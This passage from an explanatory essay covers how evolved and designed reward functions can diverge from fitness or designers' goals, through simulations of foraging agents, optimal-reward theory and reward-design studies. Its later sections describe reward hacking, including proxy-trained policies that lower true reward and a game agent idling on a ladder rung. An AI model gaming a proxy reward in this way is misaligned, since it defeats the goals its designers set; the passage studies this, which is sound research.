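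The structure of the evaluation network may also have limited what selection could do. The ideal function would score trees highly for a well-fed agent and plants highly for a hungry one. But according to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, Ackley and Littman used single-layer networks, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A nearby plant therefore adds the same amount to the score however hungry the agent is. If a tree outscores a plant at 90 units of energy, it also does at 5, and no mutation of the weights can make the preference reverse with hunger. Selection could still have raised the weight on energy, a cruder remedy that would have made losing energy in a tree count against staying there.

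Littman's recollections, given some thirty years after the runs, are the main evidence for tree senility. In 1993, Mitchell and Forrest singled out two other effects as the main findings, and neither they nor *Out of Control* mentions starvation in trees. These omissions are weak evidence against the story, since Mitchell and Forrest refer readers to the original chapter for further phenomena, and Littman was one of the two people who ran the experiment. The story is good evidence that the failure is possible, but *The Alignment Problem* gives no figures for how many agents died this way or at what age, so it is poor evidence of how common the failure is.

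Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo neither tested nor mentioned tree senility in their 2026 reimplementation. Their measure could not have detected it, because a population can last a long time while its older members starve. A proper test would record each agent's age, time spent in trees, number of offspring and cause of death, and would include a comparison group in which learning stops at some age. If too much learning causes the starvation, agents in that group should leave their trees more often and live longer. The code is public, so somebody could run this experiment, but the runs would have to be much longer than 2,000 steps for a liking for trees to evolve first.

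### How inherited behaviour can shield a bad evaluation function

Selection can miss harm that comes late, and it can also miss a poor evaluation function in agents that already behave well at birth. An evaluation function affects survival only through what the agent learns from it, so a poor one may make little difference to these agents for a long time.

Behaviour that agents once had to learn can become inborn, even though learning does not alter their genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin described how in 1896, and biologists call it the **Baldwin effect**. Suppose agents survive by learning to approach food. By chance, some of their descendants will start life with a slight tendency to approach it. These agents need less practice, make fewer harmful mistakes and leave more offspring. Over many generations, the tendency can grow until the behaviour needs no learning.

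In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of how learning can help evolution, which Mitchell and Forrest describe. Each individual has 20 connections, and its genes make each one present, absent or learnable. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings works. An individual can guess the settings of its learnable connections up to 1,000 times, and its fitness is higher the sooner it succeeds. Without learning, an individual with 19 correct connections is no fitter than one with none, so selection cannot favour partial solutions. With learning, every additional correct gene brings an advantage. An individual with ten correct connections and ten learnable ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success with each guess, which gives it about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within its lifetime. One with fifteen correct and five learnable needs about 32 guesses on average. In Hinton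 and Nowlan's runs, evolution found individuals with all 20 connections correct when they could learn, but never when they could not.

Batali and Grundy point out that individuals in this model could never learn toward the wrong goal, because the experimenters decided when each one had found the right answer and should stop guessing. Ackley and Littman's agents could learn only from their inherited evaluation functions, and selection had to keep those functions accurate as well.

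Ackley and Littman compared the genes that affected how agents approached food. In earlier generations, the evaluation genes that made agents rate being near food as good were much the same throughout the population, while the starting weights of the action network varied more. Mutation constantly introduces differences, so when a gene stays uniform, selection is usually removing agents with a different version. Later in the run, the starting weights for behaviour had become uniform and the evaluation genes had begun to vary. Ackley and Littman concluded that agents were now born approaching food, so they no longer depended on an evaluation function to teach them.

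In a related effect called **shielding**, a good inherited action network protects a bad evaluation function from selection. For example, two agents that both approach food from birth will eat about equally well and have about the same number of offspring, even if one scores food as good and the other gives it no score. Selection then favours neither agent, so mutations can accumulate in the evaluation genes.

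This protection is limited because the agent can unlearn the habit that keeps it alive. If its evaluation function scores food as bad, each approach to a plant lowers the evaluation, and the agent gradually loses the habit of approaching plants. Selection will remove the function if this happens before the agent breeds. If it happens later, the function can persist for the same reason as the liking for trees. Slow learning would make shielding more effective. Ackley and Littman had found in earlier tests that it was useful for agents to learn more slowly from punishment than from reward, and such agents would keep a good inborn habit for longer.

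Shielding can also make it harder for agents to adapt when the environment changes. If the food moves or a new kind of plant appears, the inborn behaviour may no longer work and the agents will need to learn again. By then, the evaluation function that would have guided their ancestors' learning correctly may have drifted too far to be useful.

The evidence for all this is only suggestive. Mitchell and Forrest wrote that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave both the Baldwin effect and shielding to longer, future runs. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), in which evolution changes one layer of an agent's network and learning changes another, cautions that this separation is not enough to establish the Baldwin effect. The reversal in Ackley and Littman's runs is better evidence because it is a change over time in the direction the theory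 predicts. But an evaluation gene could also start to vary for other reasons, such as food becoming easier to find.

### Harder signals, simpler worlds

Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation network's task fairly easy, because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents bred and which died. In Batali and Grundy's simulations, an agent received only the number of its current state, in binary, which did not indicate which states were good for it.

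Their worlds had 16 states and four actions. Each state added 1, 0 or −1 to the agent's fitness, but the agent never received this number. One type of agent closely followed Ackley and Littman's design, with a fixed, inherited reinforcement network that trained an action network. Populations of 60 agents evolved for several hundred generations. Agents with higher average fitness were more likely to be copied into the next generation.

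Selection sometimes produced reinforcement networks accurate enough for learning to improve the agents' behaviour, but learning helped reliably in only one of the three worlds. In that world the agents' inborn behaviour also improved over the generations, as Baldwin's theory predicts. Where learning did not help, the mistakes agents made while learning still lowered their fitness, because the program averaged fitness over the whole lifetime.

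Even in the successful world, the evolved networks systematically distorted the fitness values, and Batali and Grundy found that these distortions often made the agents behave better. The rules of that world show how a distortion could help. Every fourth state is worth +1, the state after it −1, and the next two 0. Each action moves the agent forward by one, two or three states, so it cannot get from one +1 state to another in a single move. The program treats an action as correct if the reinforcement network gives the next state more than 0.5. If the network gave more than 0.5 only to the +1 states, the program would treat every action from a +1 state as incorrect, including the two that avoid the −1 state. If the network also gave more than 0.5 to the 0 states, it would overstate their fitness, but the agent would learn to skip the −1 state.

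An inaccurate score can therefore be a success of selection, but the liking for trees was partly a failure. The evaluation function alone does not show whether selection succeeded or failed.

### What selection does with rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya returned to a world with births, deaths and hunger, but with a much simpler reward function. It has just two inherited weights, one for eating and one for the force of the agent's movements:

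reward = w(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × w(action) × force of movement

Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive reward weight for food and a negative one for movement, because moving uses energy. The weights start close to zero and mutate between generations. Unlike in Ackley and Littman's simulation, every newborn starts with a random policy, so inherited good behaviour cannot shield a bad reward function from selection.

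The simulations ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. The weight for food became positive in all five baseline runs and exceeded 4 in most agents, out of a maximum of 10. Selection evidently corrected the most important weight in this world every time. The weight for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as expected, but strongly positive in the other two, so agents in those populations were rewarded for spending energy.

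Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement may help young agents. A newborn that has never eaten gets no reward from food, and rewarding movement gives it a reason to explore until it finds some. But once it has learned to forage, the same reward can make it waste energy. If they are right, this is a milder problem similar to tree senility, in which a fixed reward function helps an agent early in life and hinders it later. They propose letting rewards change as agents grow up. They did not test whether the reward helps newborns, so their explanation is a guess.

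The result depended on where the food was. When the main feeding area moved around the world, the weight for movement became mostly negative in all five runs. When food always grew around the centre, almost nothing evolved, perhaps because being born in a good place mattered more than what an agent found rewarding.

Plenty of food also weakened selection. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents ate about four and a half times as much per step as in the baseline. Their weights for food stayed only slightly positive, and the weight for movement showed no clear tendency. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that a reward function evolves slowly when agents can survive with almost any reward function. Similarly, when the world also contained poor or poisonous food, the rewards for ordinary food still evolved reliably, but those for the less important food were unstable.

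An agent that could revise its own reward function would not have to wait for selection to correct it. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), agents in a simple ecosystem revise their rewards as they learn. The population gave up a behaviour that was initially rewarding but turned out to be harmful, and it responded appropriately when new items appeared. An agent like this might learn to leave its tree before it starved, but it would need some way to recognise that staying there was harmful. Batali and Grundy argue that if an agent learns one evaluation system, another must guide that learning, and that at least one must be innate to avoid an infinite regress. If so, an agent that revises its rewards during its life would still depend on an innate standard to guide the revisions, and selection could miss errors in that standard.

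## Why a reward that serves fitness need not resemble it

In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (2008), Griffioen, Smit and Eiben rewarded simulated animals for gaining energy to help them survive, since an animal that runs out of energy dies. The animals learned to stop mating, and the population almost died out.

### Agents that gave up mating

The world was a grid of 200 by 200 squares with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. An agent lost twice as much energy from eating a poisonous plant as it gained from eating an edible one. Agents also lost energy at every time step, even if they did nothing. Agents could mate once they were 1,000 steps old, and each parent gave a third of its current energy to the child.

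The agents in this simulation decided whether to mate, whereas in many simulations of evolution the program decides which agents reproduce. Mating was an action like any other, so learning could make it more or less frequent. Each agent inherited a decision tree with built-in preferences. It also learned preferences during its life, but did not pass these on. The agents learned using SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates its predictions using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. The reward for an action was the energy the agent gained or lost by it.

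With evolution alone, the population died out after about 1,000 steps. Adding learning kept it going much longer, but by 15,000 steps almost no agents remained. Nearly every action except eating used energy, and mating usually used the most, so agents learned to avoid it. For example, if an agent has 900 units of energy and doing nothing uses 1 unit, its reward is −1 for doing nothing and −300 for mating. The agents mated about once every 3,000 steps, but their average age was only 1,000, so births could not keep up with deaths. They mated at all only because an agent had to try mating before it could learn to avoid it, and because even older agents made about one choice in twenty at random.

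These agents had learned the behaviour that the reward signal reinforced. An agent that never mates does keep more of its energy. But fitness includes offspring, and having a child only reduced the energy reward.

Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy cost in the signal with a fixed reward for mating. They tried rewards of 0, 10,000 and 1,000,000, and the population lasted to the end of the simulation each time. Even a reward of 0 was enough, since most other actions had negative rewards. Mating still cost a third of the agent's energy, but the population survived because the reward signal no longer reflected that cost.

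Learning helped agents survive longer, but during the first 1,000 steps, agents that learned were no better at choosing edible plants than agents that did not. They had instead learned to spend much of their time doing nothing, which saved energy. Learning to tell the plants apart would have been better, but the inherited decision tree made that very difficult.

Idling had a drawback for the population, because it kept poor foragers alive and so hid them from selection. A second experiment with milder poison showed this more clearly, because evolution alone could now sustain a population. Populations with both learning and evolution were slower to stop eating poison than those with evolution alone, and they built up less energy. In this **hiding effect**, learning protects bad inborn behaviour, which is the reverse of shielding, where good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation function.

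We can learn little about evolution from the quick extinction of the populations without learning in the first experiment. The founders were at most 365 steps old at the start, so none of them could mate before about step 635. By step 1,000 the populations were gone, and no child had lived long enough to have children of its own, so selection had no time to act. The result about mating does not depend on the comparison with these populations, because it comes from changing only the reward for mating.

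The fixed reward for mating made the signal track fitness more closely, though energy less closely, because the signal no longer discouraged reproduction. Still, fitness itself, for instance 1 for every child and 0 for everything else, is often not the ideal reward, for reasons explained by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg's theory of optimal rewards.

### The optimal reward equation

In full, the formula that Singh and colleagues use to define the optimal reward function is

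r\* = arg max over r in R of E(M ~ P) E(h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩) [F(h)]

As in the shorter version in the first section, F(h) is the fitness of one lifetime, h. The full version adds these terms:

- A is the agent, including everything that affects how it learns, such as its algorithm, learning rate, discount factor and memory. A(r) is the same agent using the reward function r.
- R is the set of candidate reward functions, which has to consist of functions that this agent can compute.
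- M is a world, and P gives the probability that the agent will find itself in each possible world.
- h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩ means that h is what happens when A(r) lives in M, which is partly a matter of chance.
- The inner E averages over the different ways a life in one world could go, and the outer E averages over worlds.

A fitness-based reward function gives rewards that add up to fitness over a lifetime, such as 1 for each child. If the set of candidate reward functions, R, includes it, the optimal reward function yields at least as much average fitness, because it is by definition the best in R. This does not show that any function in R is better than the fitness-based one.

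A reward that differs from fitness can work better than fitness itself because reward has two roles, which Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call evaluation and guidance. Fitness is by definition a perfect evaluation, but it may be poor guidance, because an agent has to learn from it within one lifetime, and the events that count towards fitness may be rare or come long after the actions that led to them.

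The formula also contains A, the learner, so the best reward function depends on the learner as well as on the world. Two agents with the same fitness function in the same world may therefore need different rewards.

### A small penalty for thirst

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in the grid world where a thirsty creature cannot eat. Each of their 3,240 reward functions assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst, and the following one led to the highest fitness:

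| State of the creature | Added to fitness | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows, because the creature is hungry nearly all the time. Being thirsty as well costs it an extra 0.04 per step. Fitness includes no such penalty, yet every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. (The bottom two rows seem to favour thirst, but the creature is so rarely not hungry that this probably means little.)

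The penalty for thirst helps because Q-learning passes the value of a reward back one step at a time. If only eating brings a reward, the first meal raises only the table entry for eating. The next time the creature comes to the food, the entry for the step before can rise, and so on back along the path. The creature may need many trips before the entry for drinking rises at all. With the penalty, drinking immediately improves the reward.

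Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value improved on fitness-based rewards. Some reward functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the creatures drank far more than the winners did and ate too little. The size of the reward for mating mattered much less, since all three values worked, from 0 to a million.

Even among rewards based only on hunger, the exact numbers mattered. Giving 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly. Giving a slightly negative reward for hunger worked better, although both versions favour the same states. Singh and colleagues think the difference comes from exploration. The entries in the table start near zero. If a failed action earns 0, its entry doesn't change and the creature may keep repeating it. If the action earns −0.01, its entry falls below those of untried actions, so the creature tries one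 of them next. Subtracting a constant from all rewards does not change which policy is best in an endless life, but it can change whether the creature finds that policy before it dies.

### Playing with boxes

In a second experiment, fitness was even further removed from the behaviour the agent needed to learn. The grid was the same size, with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box held food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box had a one-in-ten chance of closing on each step. Each meal added one to fitness.

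In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food during the first 10,000, so no behaviour could increase fitness in that half of life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions searched still rewarded opening boxes from the start. It normally gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when one box was half-open.

Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness at the time. But by step 10,000 they knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and when food appeared they started eating at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening a box leads to food, and their rate of eating rose gradually. Singh and colleagues see this as a model of play in young animals, which benefits the animal later through what it has learned.

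The winning function also gave 0.5 for eating while both boxes were open and only 0.3 when just one was, so the agents learned to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close. As with thirst, this preference could go too far. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

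### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In both of these experiments, the agents had too little time to learn everything from fitness alone. With a long enough life, an unchanging world and a suitable learning algorithm, even the simple fitness-based reward would eventually have led to the best policy. Other limits do not go away with time, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis (*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, 2010) showed that a suitable reward can partly make up for these too. They wrote about artificial agents, so the designer's goal takes the place of fitness in their experiments.

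One example is a bird looking for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until it is on the same square, and it does not remember where it has already looked. It builds a model from experience and uses it to plan. After the bird has found a worm in one place, its model predicts that worms turn up there, so it goes back, even though the next worm is always in a different corridor.

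In lifetimes of 10,000 steps, birds that received a reward only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward function in the search, birds ate about 409. That function was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If it last did so ten steps ago, the second part is worth 0.89, about six times as much as a worm. Someone who saw only this formula would probably guess that its designer wanted the bird to explore and cared little about worms. The designer cared only about worms. The bird's model was still wrong, but the reward for doing something it had not done recently drove it from corridor to corridor. In longer runs of the same task, it caught about 65 per cent as many worms as an agent that could keep track of where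 it had looked.

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9 steps, and searched for the best reward at each depth. At a depth of 0, the bird acted at random whatever its reward, so a better reward could not help. At a depth of 8 or more, it could plan all the way to the worm from anywhere in the grid, and no reward was better than the designer's own. At depths in between, a different reward helped considerably, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

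The best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing is harder to learn, taking about 12,000 steps, because the agent has to carry a worm past barriers to the fish without eating it. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly favoured worms and punished eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would not have enough time left to benefit from it. At 26,000 steps and above, the best function rewarded fish and punished eating worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait. The designer's values for worms and fish were the same in every case. If the agent used these values as its reward, with at most a constant added to all of them, fishing was not worthwhile until lives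 were about 40,000 steps long.

A reward that differs from the designer's goal would not help an agent with no limits. If the agent always finds the policy that brings the most reward, giving it the designer's goal already produces the best possible behaviour. This is true by definition, and the results for a planning depth of 8 or more agree with it. Sorg and colleagues infer that such rewards become less useful as agents become less limited.

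Singh and colleagues report that the economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people. For someone who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world, wanting only to have as many descendants as possible would work strictly better than also valuing food and sex for their own sake. People lack that understanding, so it was useful for evolution to make food and sex rewarding. Sorg repeats the economists' example that many people stay afraid of a snake after learning that it is harmless. This fear can protect them even though it looks irrational, because people are not very good at telling snakes apart and finding out by experience could kill them.

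It is less clear what happens to an agent that loses its limits but keeps the reward that compensated for them. The planning experiment could not show this, because each depth had its own search for the best reward. But the formula for the bird suggests that keeping the old reward could be a problem. If the bird could suddenly remember where it had looked, it would still receive far more for doing something it had not done recently than for eating, so it might well spend time on detours it no longer needed.

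Engineers often add rewards through potential-based shaping, a more cautious method that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. This could not have helped the bird, because its faulty model made it best, under the plain reward, to keep looking in the wrong place, and shaping would have preserved that policy. With Q-learning, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting with different values in the table, and its effect fades as the agent learns. In the boxes world, it could have faded before there was any food.

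The experiments so far don't count the computation needed to find a good reward. Testing 54,000 functions in 200 worlds for 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion simulated steps, even before trying different learning rates. Evolution can search on this scale, but an engineer might do better to use the computing time on a more capable agent. Bratman and colleagues tested this by giving two kinds of agent the same computing time per decision. One kind used all of it to choose actions, while the other used part of it to improve its own reward function. The second kind did better in several simple worlds and in the board game Othello. This shows that searching for a reward can be worth the computing time, but many of these worlds were chosen to suit the method, so the result doesn't show that it usually is.

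### Rewards fitted to one learner

A reward that makes up for one agent's limits may not suit a different agent. Sorg and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that a reward can carry over to a different world. A single reward function worked well in two worlds, one with a dark room in which the agent could not tell where it was and another with a fan that blew the agent away from the food. The function gave a reward for eating, a small one for trying unfamiliar actions, and a large penalty for going where the agent's predictions often failed. But the agent was the same in both worlds and had much the same weakness, a model that was wrong about one part of the map.

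In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in the hungry-thirsty world with 5,196 reward functions, using lives of 200 steps and leaving out functions that obviously taught the wrong thing. They ranked the functions by how much of the time the agents were not hungry, then repeated this in the same world with different discount factors and learning rates. How well a reward function worked with one setting barely predicted how well it worked with another. The agreement between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

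In one case, the reward was 0.1 when the creature was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 24 per cent of their training time steps not hungry, compared with about 3 per cent for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The higher discount factor gives more weight to future rewards, which should help when food may be far away, but those agents probably did worse because of the size of the values they had to learn. An endless run of −1 is worth −5 with a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 with 0.99. If the table starts near zero, an agent with the higher discount factor has to lower its entries much further before it can tell good actions from bad ones.

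Booth and colleagues found similar results when they compared four learning algorithms using 107 reward functions. Only one of the six pairs of algorithms showed more than weak agreement. For that pair, the best function was the plain one that gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. A reward that differs from the goal is therefore not always an improvement, even for agents with ordinary limits.

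### How people choose rewards

In the best-known textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Barto also helped develop the optimal reward theory, in which the best-performing rewards do contain hints about how. In the 2010 article, he and his colleagues reconcile the two by calling the advice a good caution for designers who rely on their own judgement and noting that their own rewards came from extensive searches.

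Designers mostly rely on their own judgement. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 experts had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, work on the hungry-thirsty task for an hour. Each person chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and the people with the best results received a bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward for not being hungry, but 97 per cent of participants changed it.

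More than half of the final reward functions, 53 per cent, were wrong for at least some arrangements of the world. Even an agent that maximised them perfectly would not have done the task. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave the following rewards:

| State of the creature | Reward |
|---|---|
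| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1.0 |

The reward rises as the creature's condition improves, but the total over time can still favour staying hungry. A creature that stays beside the water collects about 0.5 per step without eating. If it goes to the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, at an extra 0.5 per step, for a gain of about 5. It then has to walk back thirsty, collecting 0.55 less per step than it would at the water. In the small grid that this participant used, neighbouring corners are 3 steps apart, so the creature loses about 1.7 on the walk back and the trip is worth making. Opposite corners are 9 steps apart, so it loses about 5 on the walk back. Over that distance it also has a 61 per cent chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food, in which case it gains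 nothing, so the best policy is to stay at the water and remain hungry.

Eighty-three per cent of participants chose each state's reward by judging how good the state was in itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. A learning algorithm optimises the total, so a reward that accurately describes how good a state is can still lead to the wrong behaviour.

Booth and colleagues also looked at whether people had fitted their rewards too closely to one learner. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and ended with one that was valid in at least the easy arrangements, 15 had earlier rejected a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's rejected function scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, while the final choice scored 1,031. This is weaker evidence of bad design than the invalid functions, because participants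 were asked to do well with an algorithm of their own choice, and a reward tailored to that algorithm may have been the right answer. Such a reward becomes a problem when someone uses it with a different algorithm or to compare two algorithms. All of this evidence comes from a single, very simple task.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice. Designers use the first definition, which states the true task, to evaluate the learner. They treat the second as a setting of the learning algorithm, which they can adjust freely to guide learning. A designer can then use a thirst penalty and still measure success by how often the creature eats.

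A reward is therefore not faulty just because it differs from fitness. The reward that taught agents to stop mating accurately measured their energy, while the penalty for thirst helped creatures eat more even though thirst did not count towards fitness.

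## Why greater competence can turn a harmless error into a fatal one

Ackley and Littman's tree-loving agents starved only after they had become good at staying among the trees, even though their evaluation function had not changed. A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

### The tree and the meadow

The model is an illustration and leaves out most of the 1991 world. On each step, an agent is either in a tree, where its reward signal is 1, or in a meadow, where the signal is 0. The agent succeeds in being in the tree with probability q on each step, so q measures its competence.

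The agent starts with 20 units of energy, uses 1 unit per step and starves when it has none left. In the meadow it finds 3 units of food per step, but there is a 2 per cent chance that a predator kills it. The tree is safe but has no food. The agent's energy therefore changes on average by

3(1 − q) − 1 = 2 − 3q

units per step, which is zero when q is 2/3. Below that level, the agent finds more food than it needs and only a predator can kill it, which takes 50/(1 − q) steps on average. Above it, the agent runs out of energy after about 20/(3q − 2) steps.

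| Competence (q) | Average reward per step | Average energy change per step | How the agent's life usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 | Predator, after 50 steps on average |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Predator, after 100 steps on average |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | Predator, after 150 steps on average |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Starvation, after about 50 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.7 | Starvation, after about 29 steps |
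| 1 | 1 | −1 | Starvation, after 20 steps |

Reward per step rises all the way down the table, but the agent's life gets longer and then much shorter. Improving from 0.5 to 2/3 adds 50 steps, and improving further to 0.9 removes about 120.

These figures ignore random swings in energy. An agent close to the break-even point can starve if it happens to spend too many steps in a row in the tree. With the swings included, the longest average life is about 128 steps, at a competence of about 0.63, so the decline starts at a slightly lower competence.

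The break-even point also depends on the food supply. If each step in the meadow gave 10 units of food, the agent could safely spend 90 per cent of its time in the tree, but with 1.5 units it could spend only a third. An agent that survives where food is plentiful can therefore starve where it is scarce, even with the same evaluation function and skill.

Selection may not correct this. Suppose each agent breeds once, at step 15, before its reserve can run out. An agent with a competence of 1 will always survive to breed, compared with 86 per cent of agents at 0.5 and 74 per cent at 0. Selection would then favour agents with a competence of 1, even though they starve five steps after breeding.

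### Why the error is hard to see in weak agents

Anyone who studied only agents with a competence below 2/3 would find that those with more reward lived longer, and might reasonably conclude that the reward signal was good. They would be right about the behaviour they had seen, but a more competent agent can behave in ways that none of those agents did.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. The definition starts from a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as the way people normally drive. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Training an agent on the true reward with its sign reversed would also give terrible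 results, but the correlation requirement excludes this case because nobody would mistake that reward function for a good proxy.

They tested the definition in five simulated environments. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training a policy on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's level every time. One environment simulated insulin treatment, with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin. There, the true reward fell from about −73,000 to −599,000. The trained policies usually reached situations that the base policy hardly ever did, where the proxy was high and the true reward low.

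### Means treated as ends

People want some things for their own sake (terminal goals) and others because of what they lead to (instrumental goals). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mix the two.

Their definition uses the true reward r, which is what a state is worth in itself, and the value V\*, which is how much reward above the long-run average will follow from that state if the agent acts as well as possible. A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale or an added constant,

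r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

The number β is the degree of conflation. It is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states:

| State | True reward | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which works with a small probability ε per step |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Go back to the common state |

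The best policy always tries to move on, while the worst stays at the instrumental goal forever, earning −1 per step.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. A full round takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. The instrumental goal's value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's, because the reward of 20 is only one step away. If β is 0.2, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is about 2.55 instead of −1. An agent that stays there collects this proxy reward on every step, while one that keeps going round averages 1.31. Maximising the proxy therefore means staying at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible policy.

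In this case the problem starts when β reaches about 0.13. If M is 200 and ε is 1/150, a β of about 0.012 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed positive degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that degree of conflation earns −1 per step.

The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments that have two properties:

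- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but they give much less reward than average.

Competence matters here much as it does in the meadow, although the paper does not vary it. Suppose that an agent tries to stay at the instrumental goal but sometimes slips and moves on by accident. With the same numbers and a β of 0.2, the results are:

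| Chance of slipping per step | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.97 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.37 | −0.69 |
| 0% | 2.55 | −1 |

The clumsiest agent does almost as well as the best policy, because it keeps reaching the terminal goal by mistake.

"Trees are good" is an error of this kind. Being near a tree helps an agent reproduce only indirectly, because an agent that is well fed and hidden from predators is more likely to breed later. The two properties also fit, since an agent can be in a tree on every step but can breed only when it has saved enough energy.

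The match with the 1991 agents isn't exact. Their reward was the change in their evaluation, so they stayed in a tree because they were punished for leaving, rather than rewarded for staying. Their evaluation function was also worse than a true value function, because they still preferred trees to food when they were hungry.

Rewarding a means to a goal can help creatures that have little time to learn, as the penalty for thirst did in the hungry-thirsty experiment. Designers often reward progress towards a goal for the same reason, but they may not notice that the reward is flawed until the agent is good enough to keep collecting it without ever reaching the goal.

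The same error can come from human choices. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream, an observer cannot tell whether they like vegetables or only want to stay healthy. One common way to learn a reward function is to have people choose between short clips of behaviour and assume that they compare only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider what is likely to follow the clip's last state. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves that connect all the states, the method then learns V\* plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 1/15, maximising this learned reward produces the worst policy whenever M is more than about 1.08.

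They think something similar happened to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained with a learned reward function in 2018. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The case suggests that the failure can occur in practice, but nobody has shown that the learned reward fits the formula.

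### When nobody can game a proxy

It would be useful to have a proxy that stays safe however competent the agent becomes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and a change that increases the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

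In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so each is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. To score higher, the robot must clean more of the rewarded rooms, and that gain is always at least as large as any loss from neglecting the kitchen.

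This works only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Always cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom with a probability of 0.6 each earns 1.2 on both measures. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

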